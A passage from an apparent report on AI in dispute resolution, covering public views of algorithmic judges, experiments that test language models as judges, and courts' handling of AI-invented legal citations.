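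Huq proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. A risk score is calibrated if its percentages match how often the predicted events happen. For example, among defendants whom a program gives a 30% chance of missing their trial, about 30% should miss it. Somebody who suspected that a program failed this standard could challenge the program as a whole.

The essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, in Psyche, makes a related case against relying on individual appeals, using school grades as an example. Suppose a program grades 1,000 pupils and gets 100 grades wrong. Fifty families appeal, most of them wealthy, but only ten of their children had the wrong grade. If the human reviewers correct eight of those ten grades but wrongly raise 15 of the others, the number of wrong grades rises from 100 to 107. The essay concludes that a review should examine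 the whole tool's performance as well as single complaints.

The scandals of the 2010s partly support Huq. A right to challenge the whole system would have helped most Robodebt recipients more than individual appeals did, and a right to a human decision would have given the Dutch parents nothing new.

The best reply is that a well-calibrated program may still measure the wrong thing. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. They also argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and might never be. The COMPAS score in Eric Loomis's case illustrates the first point. It estimated how likely he was to commit another crime, but the judge had to decide what sentence he deserved, which even a perfectly calibrated estimate could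 not determine.

Calibration also needs a later event to check against. A defendant on bail either comes to court or doesn't, although nobody learns what the defendants who stayed in jail would have done. No later event will show whether Doyle used her carpet reasonably. Huq's proposal therefore works best for predictions and arithmetic, and leaves open who should decide questions of judgment. Adding a person to the process is not an easy solution, since Solove and Matsumi say that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output.

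### How fair do people think AI judges are?

Wu (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?*, warned that courts might be replaced, as well as face hard cases, and noted that algorithms were already taking over decisions about forbidden speech on major online platforms. Wu still thought human judges had an obvious advantage in procedural fairness. The Regulatory Review, by contrast, suggested that the public's preference for human decisions might weaken over time. This matters in practice because people obey the law partly out of a belief that its procedures are fair, according to earlier psychological research.

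Chen and colleagues tested this in two experiments. For the first, in September 2020, they recruited 1,710 people to match the US population on age, gender, race and politics. Each participant read one story about a man called John Smith, who loses in every version. In some stories, an arbitrator refuses John a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says has a smudged lens. In others, John fails to get bail on a drug charge, or receives the maximum of 15 years for manslaughter after a bank teller dies of a heart attack during his robbery.

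The researchers varied three other details at random:

- A person or an algorithm made the decision. The stories described both as highly competent.
- John either had a hearing or did not. When an algorithm decided, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.
- The decision followed a flowchart that anyone could check, or was too complex to describe in simple terms.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the person. A hearing and a decision that people could follow each raised the rating by about 0.3 points. The researchers had thought people might accept an algorithm more readily in a case about a camera than in one about a prison sentence, but they found no reliable difference in the gap.

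The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and a larger sample of 5,086 people. The algorithm's penalty was 0.58 points this time. The averages below come from the study's regression results:

| Procedure | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Hearing | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Decision hard to follow | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Decision easy to follow | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |

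A hearing made the algorithm seem fairer, and so did a decision that people could follow, but each did the same for the human judge, so the gap between algorithm and judge didn't shrink. The gap closed only when the researchers compared an algorithm that had both features with a human judge who had neither, because the two features together added 0.582 points (0.287 + 0.295), almost exactly the algorithm's penalty of 0.578.

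Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could matter in practice because many human procedures are poor. The adjudicators of English deposit disputes, for example, give reasons but never meet the parties. If these results carried over to England, software that gave equally clear reasons and let Doyle speak would offset about half of its penalty.

The researchers also examined what explained the gap. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for about 29% of it, and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. The belief that it did not understand John's point of view accounted for 12%, and the belief that he had too little chance to speak for only 2%. This suggests that people object mainly because they doubt the algorithm's competence, and that better software would reduce the gap. But the percentages depend on a strong assumption, which the researchers could not check,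 about what else might influence both these beliefs and the fairness ratings.

There are other reasons for caution. The participants read a short story about a stranger, which told them that a hearing would let the algorithm assess John's credibility and emotions. They were all Americans, and they answered before conversational chatbots were in wide use. More importantly, people can be wrong about whether a procedure is fair. Chen and colleagues warn that a designer could add a long hearing that never changes the result, or a soothing explanation that is untrue. Either might raise the ratings but would be the sort of sham that Fuller condemned.

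*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) later examined how much human involvement people want, using stories about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants rated decisions fairest when a machine made a prediction and a person was closely involved in the decision, and least fair when the machine decided alone. A research summary by the US National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023) adds that people accept AI more readily when it gathers the initial information for a case. The NCSC was unsure why, but suggested that people may be used to search engines, or may hope that AI will stop a judge from forming an opinion first and then looking for support.

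These findings favour decision support over automated decisions. But they describe what people believe about fairness, and involving a person can reassure the public without improving the decision.

### Estonia's "robot judge"

Writers on AI judges often mentioned Estonia as the country that was building one. The story came from a *Wired* article of 25 March 2019, and the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated it within days. According to these reports, the justice ministry had asked Estonia's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design an AI judge for small claims, whose decisions a human judge could revise. Chen and colleagues also wrote that Estonia was piloting such a system, for claims below €7,000.

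Estonia was not developing an AI judge. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (February 2022) called the Wired article misleading and said that the Estonian public sector had never had such a project "or even an ambition" to have one. *Robot judge*, an article by Ellex, a law firm with an office in Estonia, also says that the country has no AI judges in use.

The ministry did plan to automate a simpler procedure, the order for payment. A creditor asks the court to order a debtor to pay a sum of money, and the court does so unless the debtor objects. Software already produced and sent the documents, which needed no signature, while court officials handled tasks such as checking debtors' addresses. NJORD, another law firm, reports that Estonia's county courts received 45,566 applications for these orders in 2020, compared with 33,658 civil matters.

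Most of the arguments over AI judges hardly apply to this procedure, because the court has nothing to decide when a debtor accepts the debt. The main risk is a mistake about whether he has accepted it. A debtor who never received the claim could not object to it, much like the people whose Robodebt letters went to old addresses. The ministry's two machine-learning projects at the time were even more modest. One transcribed court hearings, and the other removed names from published judgments.

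## Language models tested as judges, 2023 to 2026

In 2019, Volokh proposed that experts rate an AI judge by how persuasive its opinions were, but no program could then write an opinion worth reading. By 2023, language models could write a fluent one in seconds, so researchers could test the argument that AI judges would not be competent.

Fluency was a poor guide to competence. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Less than 40% of their legal reasoning was accurate. Yet GPT-4.1's drafts looked so much like real judicial documents that a non-expert might have taken them for professional work. Claude's answer was more than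 3,500 words long and contained contradictions and invented legal provisions. Volokh's panel of retired judges would probably have failed all three models, though litigants might have passed them.

Researchers can grade a model's exam answers against a marking scheme. To compare the model with working judges, they need judges who have decided the same case, and judges seldom agree to take part in experiments.

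### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave a language model a case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, had supported a Bosnian Serb army that attacked Muslim civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes, but the appeal judges overturned the conviction in 2013 because prosecutors had not proved that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

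Each judge in the experiment read the trial judgment, a statement of agreed facts, both sides' arguments, the tribunal's statute and one earlier appeal decision. The judge then had to affirm the conviction or reverse it, all within an hour. Spamann and Klöhn replaced Perišić with a fictional defendant and varied two details:

- **Sympathy.** Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.
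- **Precedent.** For some judges, the earlier decision held that the crime does not require specific direction, which supports the conviction. For others, it held that the crime does require it, which supports reversal.

A defendant's behaviour after the war should not affect the elements of the crime, so a formalist would follow the precedent. A realist might be more lenient towards Horvat than towards Vuković. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it.

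The two details produce four versions of the case. Posner and Saran gave each version to GPT-4o 25 times, for a total of 100 runs. The trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words, more than GPT-4o could take in, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. Spamann and Klöhn had also tested 91 law students. The percentages below show how often each group affirmed the conviction. They are derived from the differences and regression results that Posner and Saran report.

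| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

In the top row, Horvat is the sympathetic defendant and the precedent counts against him. GPT-4o affirmed his conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40% of the judges did. The students affirmed it nearly as often as GPT-4o. When the judges read about Vuković instead, with the same precedent and much the same conduct, all of them affirmed.

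Posner and Saran concluded that GPT-4o was a competent, formalist judge, but the bottom half of the table suggests it was less formalist than they claimed. When the precedent supported reversal, GPT-4o still affirmed in about three-quarters of its runs. The precedent lowered its affirmance rate by 22 points, which is statistically significant but far from strict adherence, and the students followed it more closely. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o leans towards affirming because real appeal courts affirm most of the decisions they review, and the model learned from texts that reflect this.

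The judges' figures are also unreliable because, with 31 judges and four versions, each percentage is based on about eight people on average. These small numbers may explain why the judges affirmed Horvat's conviction twice as often when the precedent was on his side, a result that neither formalism nor realism predicts.

The judges, the students and GPT-4o also explained their decisions in a paragraph. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its paragraphs, and the judges did so in 61% of theirs. None of the paragraphs mentioned sympathy. Three judges gave reasons for affirming and then voted to reverse, apparently by mistake, whereas GPT-4o's reasons always matched its decision.

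Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by telling it that real judges consider sympathy. Its opinions mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work but treated it as irrelevant, and its decisions no longer responded to the precedent. When they asked it to predict how many of 25 judges would affirm, it answered 17 or 18 in every version, although the share of real judges who affirmed ranged from 40% to 100%.

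Posner and Saran also repeated the original experiment with six other models. Five, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, decided more like the students than the judges. The exception was GPT-4.1, which in one set of runs reached the opposite result from the one the precedent supported. Meta's Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that some newer models responded to sympathetic details because they could read the whole file, while GPT-4o's summaries had probably lost those details. But by their own account, the details were in the agreed facts and the arguments, which GPT-4o had received in full, so the summaries do not explain why it did not respond to them.

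### A car accident and two states' laws

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a case more typical of a judge's work than a war crimes appeal. It came from an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. In the case, Beatrice Parker is badly hurt in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court values her pain and suffering and similar losses at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive the full amount, but Kansas law, as the file describes it, caps such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

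The friends live in one of these states and crash in the other. Rodgers later moves away, and Parker sues him in his new state. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the place where the accident happened. This is a rule, because one fact settles the matter. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute. This is a standard, because the court has to weigh several connections. Klerman and Spamann read South Dakota's precedents as favoring the law of the state where both friends lived at the time of the accident. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic.

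GPT-5 decided the case 200 times and chose the law that the experimenters counted as correct every time. The judges did so 52% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. The judges' results varied a great deal with the court and the correct law:

| Court | Correct law, according to the experimenters | Judges who applied it | Runs of GPT-5 that applied it |
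|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas, with the cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska, without a cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas, with the cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska, without a cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |

Under Wyoming's rule, 10 of 13 judges (77%) chose the correct law, compared with only 22 of 48 (46%) under South Dakota's standard. The overall figure of 52% therefore mostly reflects judges applying South Dakota's standard, where the correct answer is less certain. According to one legal text in the file, the shared home state is only "likely" to have the most significant relationship. One judge who chose Kansas pointed out that the car came from a Kansas rental company and that Parker had all her treatment there. Posner and Saran doubt that such a decision was wrong and accept that the gap between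 judges and models may be smaller than it looks.

The design also makes it hard to say why the judges did better in Wyoming. They may have found a rule easier to follow than a standard. But the two courts' tests also differ in content, since Wyoming's points to the place of the accident and South Dakota's to the friends' home. Judges who thought the place of the accident should decide the matter would have appeared to follow the law in Wyoming but not in South Dakota. Separating the two explanations would require a rule and a standard that point to the same state.

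Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%, slightly below the judges. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it applied the law of the friends' home state in every run, which was always correct in South Dakota and never in Wyoming.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest models in these experiments, date from 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since. The older models' scores are weak evidence of what AI can do at the end of 2026. The results changed quickly, as the lowest scores came from models released only months before GPT-5.

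### What the simulated files left out

In both experiments, somebody else had already done much of a judge's work. A court had established the facts, so nobody had to question a witness, order a missing document or decide whether a photograph was genuine. The file contained the relevant law, so the models did not have to search for it, a task in which they have tended to invent cases. The human judges also worked under artificial conditions, with less than an hour and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so their scores may understate how well they decide real cases.

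In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) set out what a system must do before a court could rely on its answers. It must work out which court may hear the case and which country's law governs it. It must rank a treaty or constitution above an ordinary statute and a statute above a decree, and prefer a specific law, such as one on consumer sales, to a general one. It must distinguish the part of an earlier judgment that decided the case from the judge's passing remarks. It must also use the version of the law in force when the events happened, unless a later law provides otherwise.

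GPT-5's results suggest that a model can now meet one of these requirements, choosing between two states' laws, when the legal sources are in the file. But the same experiment shows why the date of a law matters. Kansas's highest court struck down the state's cap on damages in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had tested their judges. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 whether Kansas had a cap, it answered yes each time, which matched the file and was correct for the experiment. In a real case over a recent accident, a judge who relied on such an outdated file would deprive Parker of $500,000.

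Linna and Linna also stress the burden of proof. A judge cannot refuse to decide a case because the evidence is unclear, so the party with the burden of proof loses. In the deposit dispute, suppose software estimates a 40% chance that Doyle owes Marsh the £120 for cleaning. It might award Marsh 40% of that sum, or £48, as a compromise. The correct award is nothing, because Marsh has the burden of proof.

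Linna and Linna did not test any models, so their list covers things to examine rather than observed errors. They considered remedies such as connecting a model to a legal database or having several models check one another's work, and expected these to help with narrow problems but not with discretion or giving transparent reasons. They advised starting with simple cases and moving to harder ones only as the technology improves.

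### Asking the same question again

A model that decides a case correctly once can still be unreliable if it gives a different answer when asked again. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested for this with 500 federal appeals on which the judges had disagreed. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a model summarise the facts and each side's best arguments, then asked three other models 20 times who should win each case. They used the same wording each time and set the models to be as predictable as possible.

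A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers, was tested on 50 questions and was unstable on 14 of them, or 28%. All four models date from 2024.

A split of 19 to 1 counts as unstable here, just as a split of 10 to 10 does, so the percentages overstate how often a litigant's result would depend on chance. Experienced judges had also disagreed on these questions. When a legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model, the expert found no unsound analysis in either answer. The model had weighed the arguments differently. A human judge might do the same on another day, but researchers can't test this by having her decide the same case afresh, because she would remember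 it.

Still, a litigant can reasonably object to a result that depends on chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall that Virginia's highest court removed a judge who had settled a child custody question by tossing a coin. GPT-4o scored well in both judicial experiments, but when Posner and Saran reran the war-crimes appeal with settings meant to reproduce each earlier answer, 24 of its 100 decisions changed.

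A deposit scheme could use repetition as a safeguard by running every file 20 times and sending it to a human adjudicator if the answers differed. D'Amato similarly wanted a higher court to review any case in which his computer's score was close to zero. Repeated runs would help catch close cases, but would miss those in which the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Wording and advocacy

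Repeating a question in identical wording is a mild test, because in practice someone chooses how to word the question. In an American case about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing a trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what the word ordinarily means. He reasoned that they could help show how people use everyday English because they had learned from so much of it.

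*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, asking in nine different ways whether the policy covered the loss. Some changes in wording were tiny, such as "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Others reversed the question, for example by asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered. All nine versions should have led to the same decision. A model gave the same decision every time in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

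That result sounds worse than it is. Most of the models were small, and the researchers excluded those with extensive further training, apart from GPT-4. Some of the questions would also confuse a person. GPT-4 was fully consistent on only five of the 138 disputes, but at least seven of its nine answers agreed on 125 of them.

The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 people who had judged the same disputes. GPT-4's answers to the plainest version of the question could predict the majority's view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, and the tub cracks and leaks. Her policy covers water damage from "an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her, but only 17% of people did.

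Newer models seem less fragile. In the car-accident case, Posner and Saran told GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment and that they had deliberately set details such as the parties' characters. It still chose the correct law every time. However, this tested only one change of wording in one case. Purushothama and colleagues identify a risk that would remain even if such changes rarely mattered. Someone who wants a particular result can keep rephrasing the question until the model gives it. A scheme could prevent this by fixing the wording for everyone, but then whoever writes the question would influence thousands of awards.

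The parties' own words, by contrast, are supposed to influence the result. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a judge must be open to persuasion but should not simply side with the better advocate. They took 15 appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They had stronger and weaker models write the arguments for each side and measured how much the advocate's quality changed another model's verdict.

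This comes close to testing Fuller's condition that a good argument can change the result. But Doyle's hearing is unfair if the verdict goes to whichever side pays for the better drafting tool. Suttle and Lillis note that earlier research on other subjects found larger models harder to persuade. That could be an improvement, depending on which arguments the models resist.

### Do judges make mistakes, or do models miss the point?

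If the newest models do apply the law more strictly than judges, one interpretation is that the models make fewer mistakes. The judges' own explanations in the car-accident case support this. Of the 48 judges in the South Dakota version, 26 did not choose the law of the state where both friends had lived. Fourteen of those 26 mistakenly looked at where the friends lived when the case came to court instead of when the accident happened. Some of the 14 applied the cap and others avoided it, so a wish to help Parker cannot explain the mistake.

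Posner and Saran also cite a 2018 study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. A statistical model predicted that risk much better than the judges did, partly because many judges also considered how serious the alleged crime was, contrary to the statute. Using the model could have cut the number of people in jail by 41.9% without an increase in crime.

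The other interpretation is that judges sometimes have good reason to depart from a rule, and that a model that never does so fails to do part of a judge's job. The car-accident case again offers some evidence. If all the judges had followed the law as the experimenters defined it, 46% would have applied the cap, but only 31% did. The judges had read a detailed account of Parker's injuries, and a cap would have denied her two-thirds of the sum that a court thought she deserved. Two judges in Wyoming openly used a public-policy exception to avoid the cap. The highest courts of 14 states have struck down similar caps.

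This second interpretation fits the cap better than the war-crimes appeal. A judge who thinks it unjust to leave an injured woman without full compensation can defend that view in public. Reversing Horvat's conviction because he behaved well afterwards is much harder to defend, and none of the judges tried. Remorse may be a good reason for a shorter sentence, but the question was whether he had committed the crime.

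In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran favour the second interpretation. They argue that if GPT-4o is a better judge than the professionals, the students must be too, which hardly anyone believes. But being better at one task does not make someone better at the whole job. Students may well be better at applying a single precedent to agreed facts within an hour and still be much worse at running a trial or noticing that a rule has begun to cause injustice, and the same could be true of a model.

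*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares the training of AI systems with the way judges work. When rules and precedents leave several answers open, judges turn to principles such as fairness, and developers already train models on written principles and example cases. Posner and Saran are more doubtful that developers could train a model to depart from rules when a good judge would. Judges seldom write down the considerations that move them, so a model that learns from their opinions learns the official reasons instead of the actual ones. If developers copied judges fully, the model would decide for one set of reasons and publish another, and Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting that.

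For Doyle and Marsh, the choice between the interpretations depends partly on the question. Neither gains from an adjudicator who miscalculates the value of a two-year-old carpet. But if a standard deduction would be plainly unfair in Doyle's case, she needs someone who can see that and has the authority to act on it. The experiments measured how often judges and models departed from the law, but not how often a departure was justified, because that would require agreement on what was just.

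### Does it matter how a judge reaches a decision?

Some legal scholars reject comparing models with judges by their results. In their view, a text is a judgment only if somebody reached it by establishing the facts, understanding the law and deciding for reasons that she can give to the parties. A model's text may therefore be indistinguishable from a judge's and still not be a judgment. They think this difference is one of kind, so they do not expect better models to remove it. The newer experiments affect each of these three parts of a judge's work differently.

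**Fact-finding.** A judge who hears witnesses has to talk to them, notice what they avoid and understand what they mean. One objection to AI judges is that a model processes words, and perhaps tones of voice and facial expressions, without understanding the person. The experiments did not test this, because they gave the models settled facts. Linna and Linna add that training a model on more law would not help it decide whether somebody was in a certain place at a certain time. The objection applies less to English deposit disputes, where adjudicators never meet the parties and a model would lack only the human adjudicator's experience of people and homes. It also assumes that judges read witnesses well, which would need separate evidence.

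GPT-5's results considerably weaken the objection that applying law requires interpretation and discretion, which a model can only imitate. GPT-5 applied a rule and a standard to varied facts 200 times without making what the experimenters defined as an error, and Posner and Saran found its explanations clear and accurate.

Defenders can repeat the objection, which Volokh tried to answer, that a model can produce the right output without following a rule. GPT-4.1's results give this objection some support. It scored perfectly on the South Dakota cases, so anyone who had tested it only on those would have concluded that it understood the standard. The Wyoming cases showed that it was choosing the friends' home state regardless of the law.

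But a test of results revealed GPT-4.1's shortcomings, and GPT-5 passed the same test. The more varied the cases in which a model gives the right answer, the less the distinction matters to a litigant who wants the law applied correctly. It still matters in cases unlike those tested. The experiments also did little to test true discretion, where the law leaves a judge free to choose between two defensible results, because they scored each decision against a single correct answer.

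A judge has a duty to justify her decision to the people it affects. One objection to AI judges is that a model's explanation does not fulfill this duty, because it may have no connection with how the model reached the result. Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment supports this objection. They told GPT-4o to decide Horvat's case according to five legal philosophies, and it affirmed his conviction every time, changing only the justification. When they told it to be a realist, its explanation emphasized the practical benefits of the rule it was already applying. When they asked for a decision without any explanation, the overall pattern of results hardly changed. This suggests that the stated reasons did little to produce the result.

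GPT-5's well-written explanations do not show that it gave its real reasons, because a good explanation can be as detached from the decision as a bad one. The human judges did no better by this measure, since Horvat's character apparently influenced them and none of them mentioned it. If a judgment requires the real reasons, then some of their decisions were not judgments either. The remaining objection is that a judge can be called to account for reasons she has signed. Improving a model's answers would not meet that objection, because it concerns responsibility rather than competence.

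The scholars who make this objection conclude that a country could not introduce AI judges without rethinking what courts are for in a democracy. That may be right for courts, but it is a weaker objection for the many bodies outside the courts that settle disputes. These include the deposit scheme, whose adjudicators are not judges and whose decisions set no precedent. Doyle and Marsh could accept that a program's award is not a judgment and still agree to be bound by it.

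## AI tools in real disputes, 2023 to 2026

In the experiments, language models worked from complete files with agreed facts. Litigants and lawyers who use the same models in a real dispute have to supply the facts themselves, and many cannot easily check the answer.

### Help for people without a lawyer

Many people with a legal problem have no better source of help than an AI tool. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. People who are not poor can also struggle to get help when the sum in dispute is small. If a solicitor charged Hannah Doyle £200 an hour, three hours of work would cost £600, almost as much as the £620 Colin Marsh wants to keep.

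A chatbot can read her tenancy agreement and draft a reply for little or nothing. It might tell her to ask Marsh for proof of his cleaning claim, which could save her £120.

It could also cost her money, because the answer depends on what she types, and someone who doesn't know the law may not know which facts matter. Suppose she asks the chatbot whether a landlord can charge for a worn carpet but doesn't mention that somebody spilled something on it. She gets the answer that she owes nothing, so she turns down Marsh's offer to settle for £200, and the adjudicator awards him £300, which is £100 more than she would have paid.

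There is more evidence about the people who advise such litigants. Kieslich and colleagues cite a field study by Chien and Kim in which legal aid staff used AI tools for a month. Of these staff, 90% said they were more productive, and 75% intended to keep using the tools. They saw uses in summarising documents, preliminary research, first drafts and translation. However, the staff judged their own productivity, and the figures do not show whether their clients got better results. Legal aid staff are also more able than a tenant to recognise a bad draft.

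Lawyers with paying clients also adopted the tools early. In a 2023 survey for the European Legal Tech Association, 44% of respondents used generative AI every week, and a 2024 survey found that 41 of the 100 largest American law firms used AI.

### Invented cases

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline and the first well-known case of AI-invented citations. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, the lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal precedents. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, also written by ChatGPT. Castel found bad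 faith because they had misled the court after the problem came to light. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named on an invented opinion.

Such cases soon became common. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put Damien Charlotin's worldwide total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The total reached 1,455 by 17 May 2026. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, put it at 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States, which is about three times the December figure.

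Charlotin includes decisions where the court found or implied that somebody had relied on false AI-generated content, and a few where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The total is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many people filed AI-assisted documents without trouble. It would rise if more people used AI, if judges checked more carefully, or if the tools got worse. The total also leaves out invented cases that no judge noticed.

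People without lawyers account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, found that the lawyers in a sample of 114 such cases came overwhelmingly from solo or small firms. These firms may have less money for research databases, as the lawyers in *Mata* did, and fewer colleagues to check a draft.

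In an early case from Maine, a litigant without a lawyer cited two invented precedents, and the court dismissed the complaint and ordered the litigant to pay legal costs. By Vaquill AI's count, 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Among entries that record a sum of money, the median is $3,000 and the largest is more than $110,000. Opponents also lose time searching for each case before they can tell the court that it doesn't exist.

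In several of these cases, judges based the penalty partly on how the lawyer behaved afterwards. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. This gives some support to the responsibility argument, that someone must answer for the result, because a court can question a lawyer, test her excuses and suspend her, but cannot do the same to the software that generated the fake case.

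British courts have similar problems. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's list, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI tool had made up.

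In another of the 25 cases, which did not involve a false citation, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother after a serious assault. The officer asked it for "the most tear-jerking" victim statement, one that would bring the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. A victim's statement is one of the few parts of a criminal case that belong to the victim. Christie complained that the state takes the conflict away from the victim, and here an official also used software to take over her words.

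### Errors in legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools try to prevent invented cases by having the software search a legal database and then write its answer from the documents it finds. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, reduces errors but does not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Magesh and colleagues tested leading products and found that they hallucinated in 17% to 33% of queries. According to Kieslich and colleagues, GPT-4, a general-purpose model, answered 43% of queries inaccurately.

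Magesh and colleagues gave several reasons for the errors. A tool may fail to find the most relevant source, or cite a real document that doesn't apply. It may agree with a mistaken user, or find the right source and reason badly from it. If Doyle's lawyer asked about wear and tear in a home, a tool might cite a real case about an office lease. That mistake is harder to catch than an invented case, because the lawyer would have to read the case, not just check that it exists.

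These tests date from 2024, and companies have replaced the models since, so the percentages are not a fair measure of the tools on sale at the end of 2026. But courts still see such errors. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. The court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted companies. Of the American database entries that involve lawyers, roughly 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers. Most entries do not identify the tool, so these figures can't show which product is safest.

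### What a hundred people expected

Court records show mistakes that somebody caught, but not what people hope for or fear from AI. To find out, Kieslich and colleagues asked 100 people in March and April 2025 to write a short story about a legal dispute five years in the future. They used an online survey panel to recruit 25 citizens and 25 legal professionals in each of the EU and the United States. Each participant had to spend at least 25 minutes writing and promise not to use a language model. The researchers checked every story with an AI-text detector and contacted the writers of suspicious ones. As a result, 19 people withdrew their stories, and the researchers recruited replacements.

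In the stories, AI was involved at every stage of a dispute. Chatbots told people about their rights, and other tools assigned cases to lawyers, searched for precedents, drafted complaints and summarised hours of police video. One European lawyer imagined a tool called "Lawyerless" that proposes a settlement under a judge's supervision. Other writers described AI judges whose rulings bind the parties.

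The researchers sorted the content into six types of task, five types of risk and four types of benefit. They counted each type at most once per story, so a group of 25 stories could have at most 150 counts for tasks, 125 for risks and 100 for benefits.

| Group | Tasks | Risks | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU citizens | 30 | 23 | 14 |
| EU legal professionals | 41 | 30 | 23 |
| US citizens | 36 | 27 | 27 |
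| US legal professionals | 53 | 21 | 25 |

All four groups expected AI to save time and money, and the risk each raised most often was that it would make mistakes. In one American legal professional's story, an AI tool translates and summarises an asylum seeker's account in a way that understates what happened to her. A paralegal trusts the summary, and the client loses her case. The groups' emphasis on errors fits Chen and colleagues' finding that people object to algorithmic judges mainly because they doubt the judges' competence.

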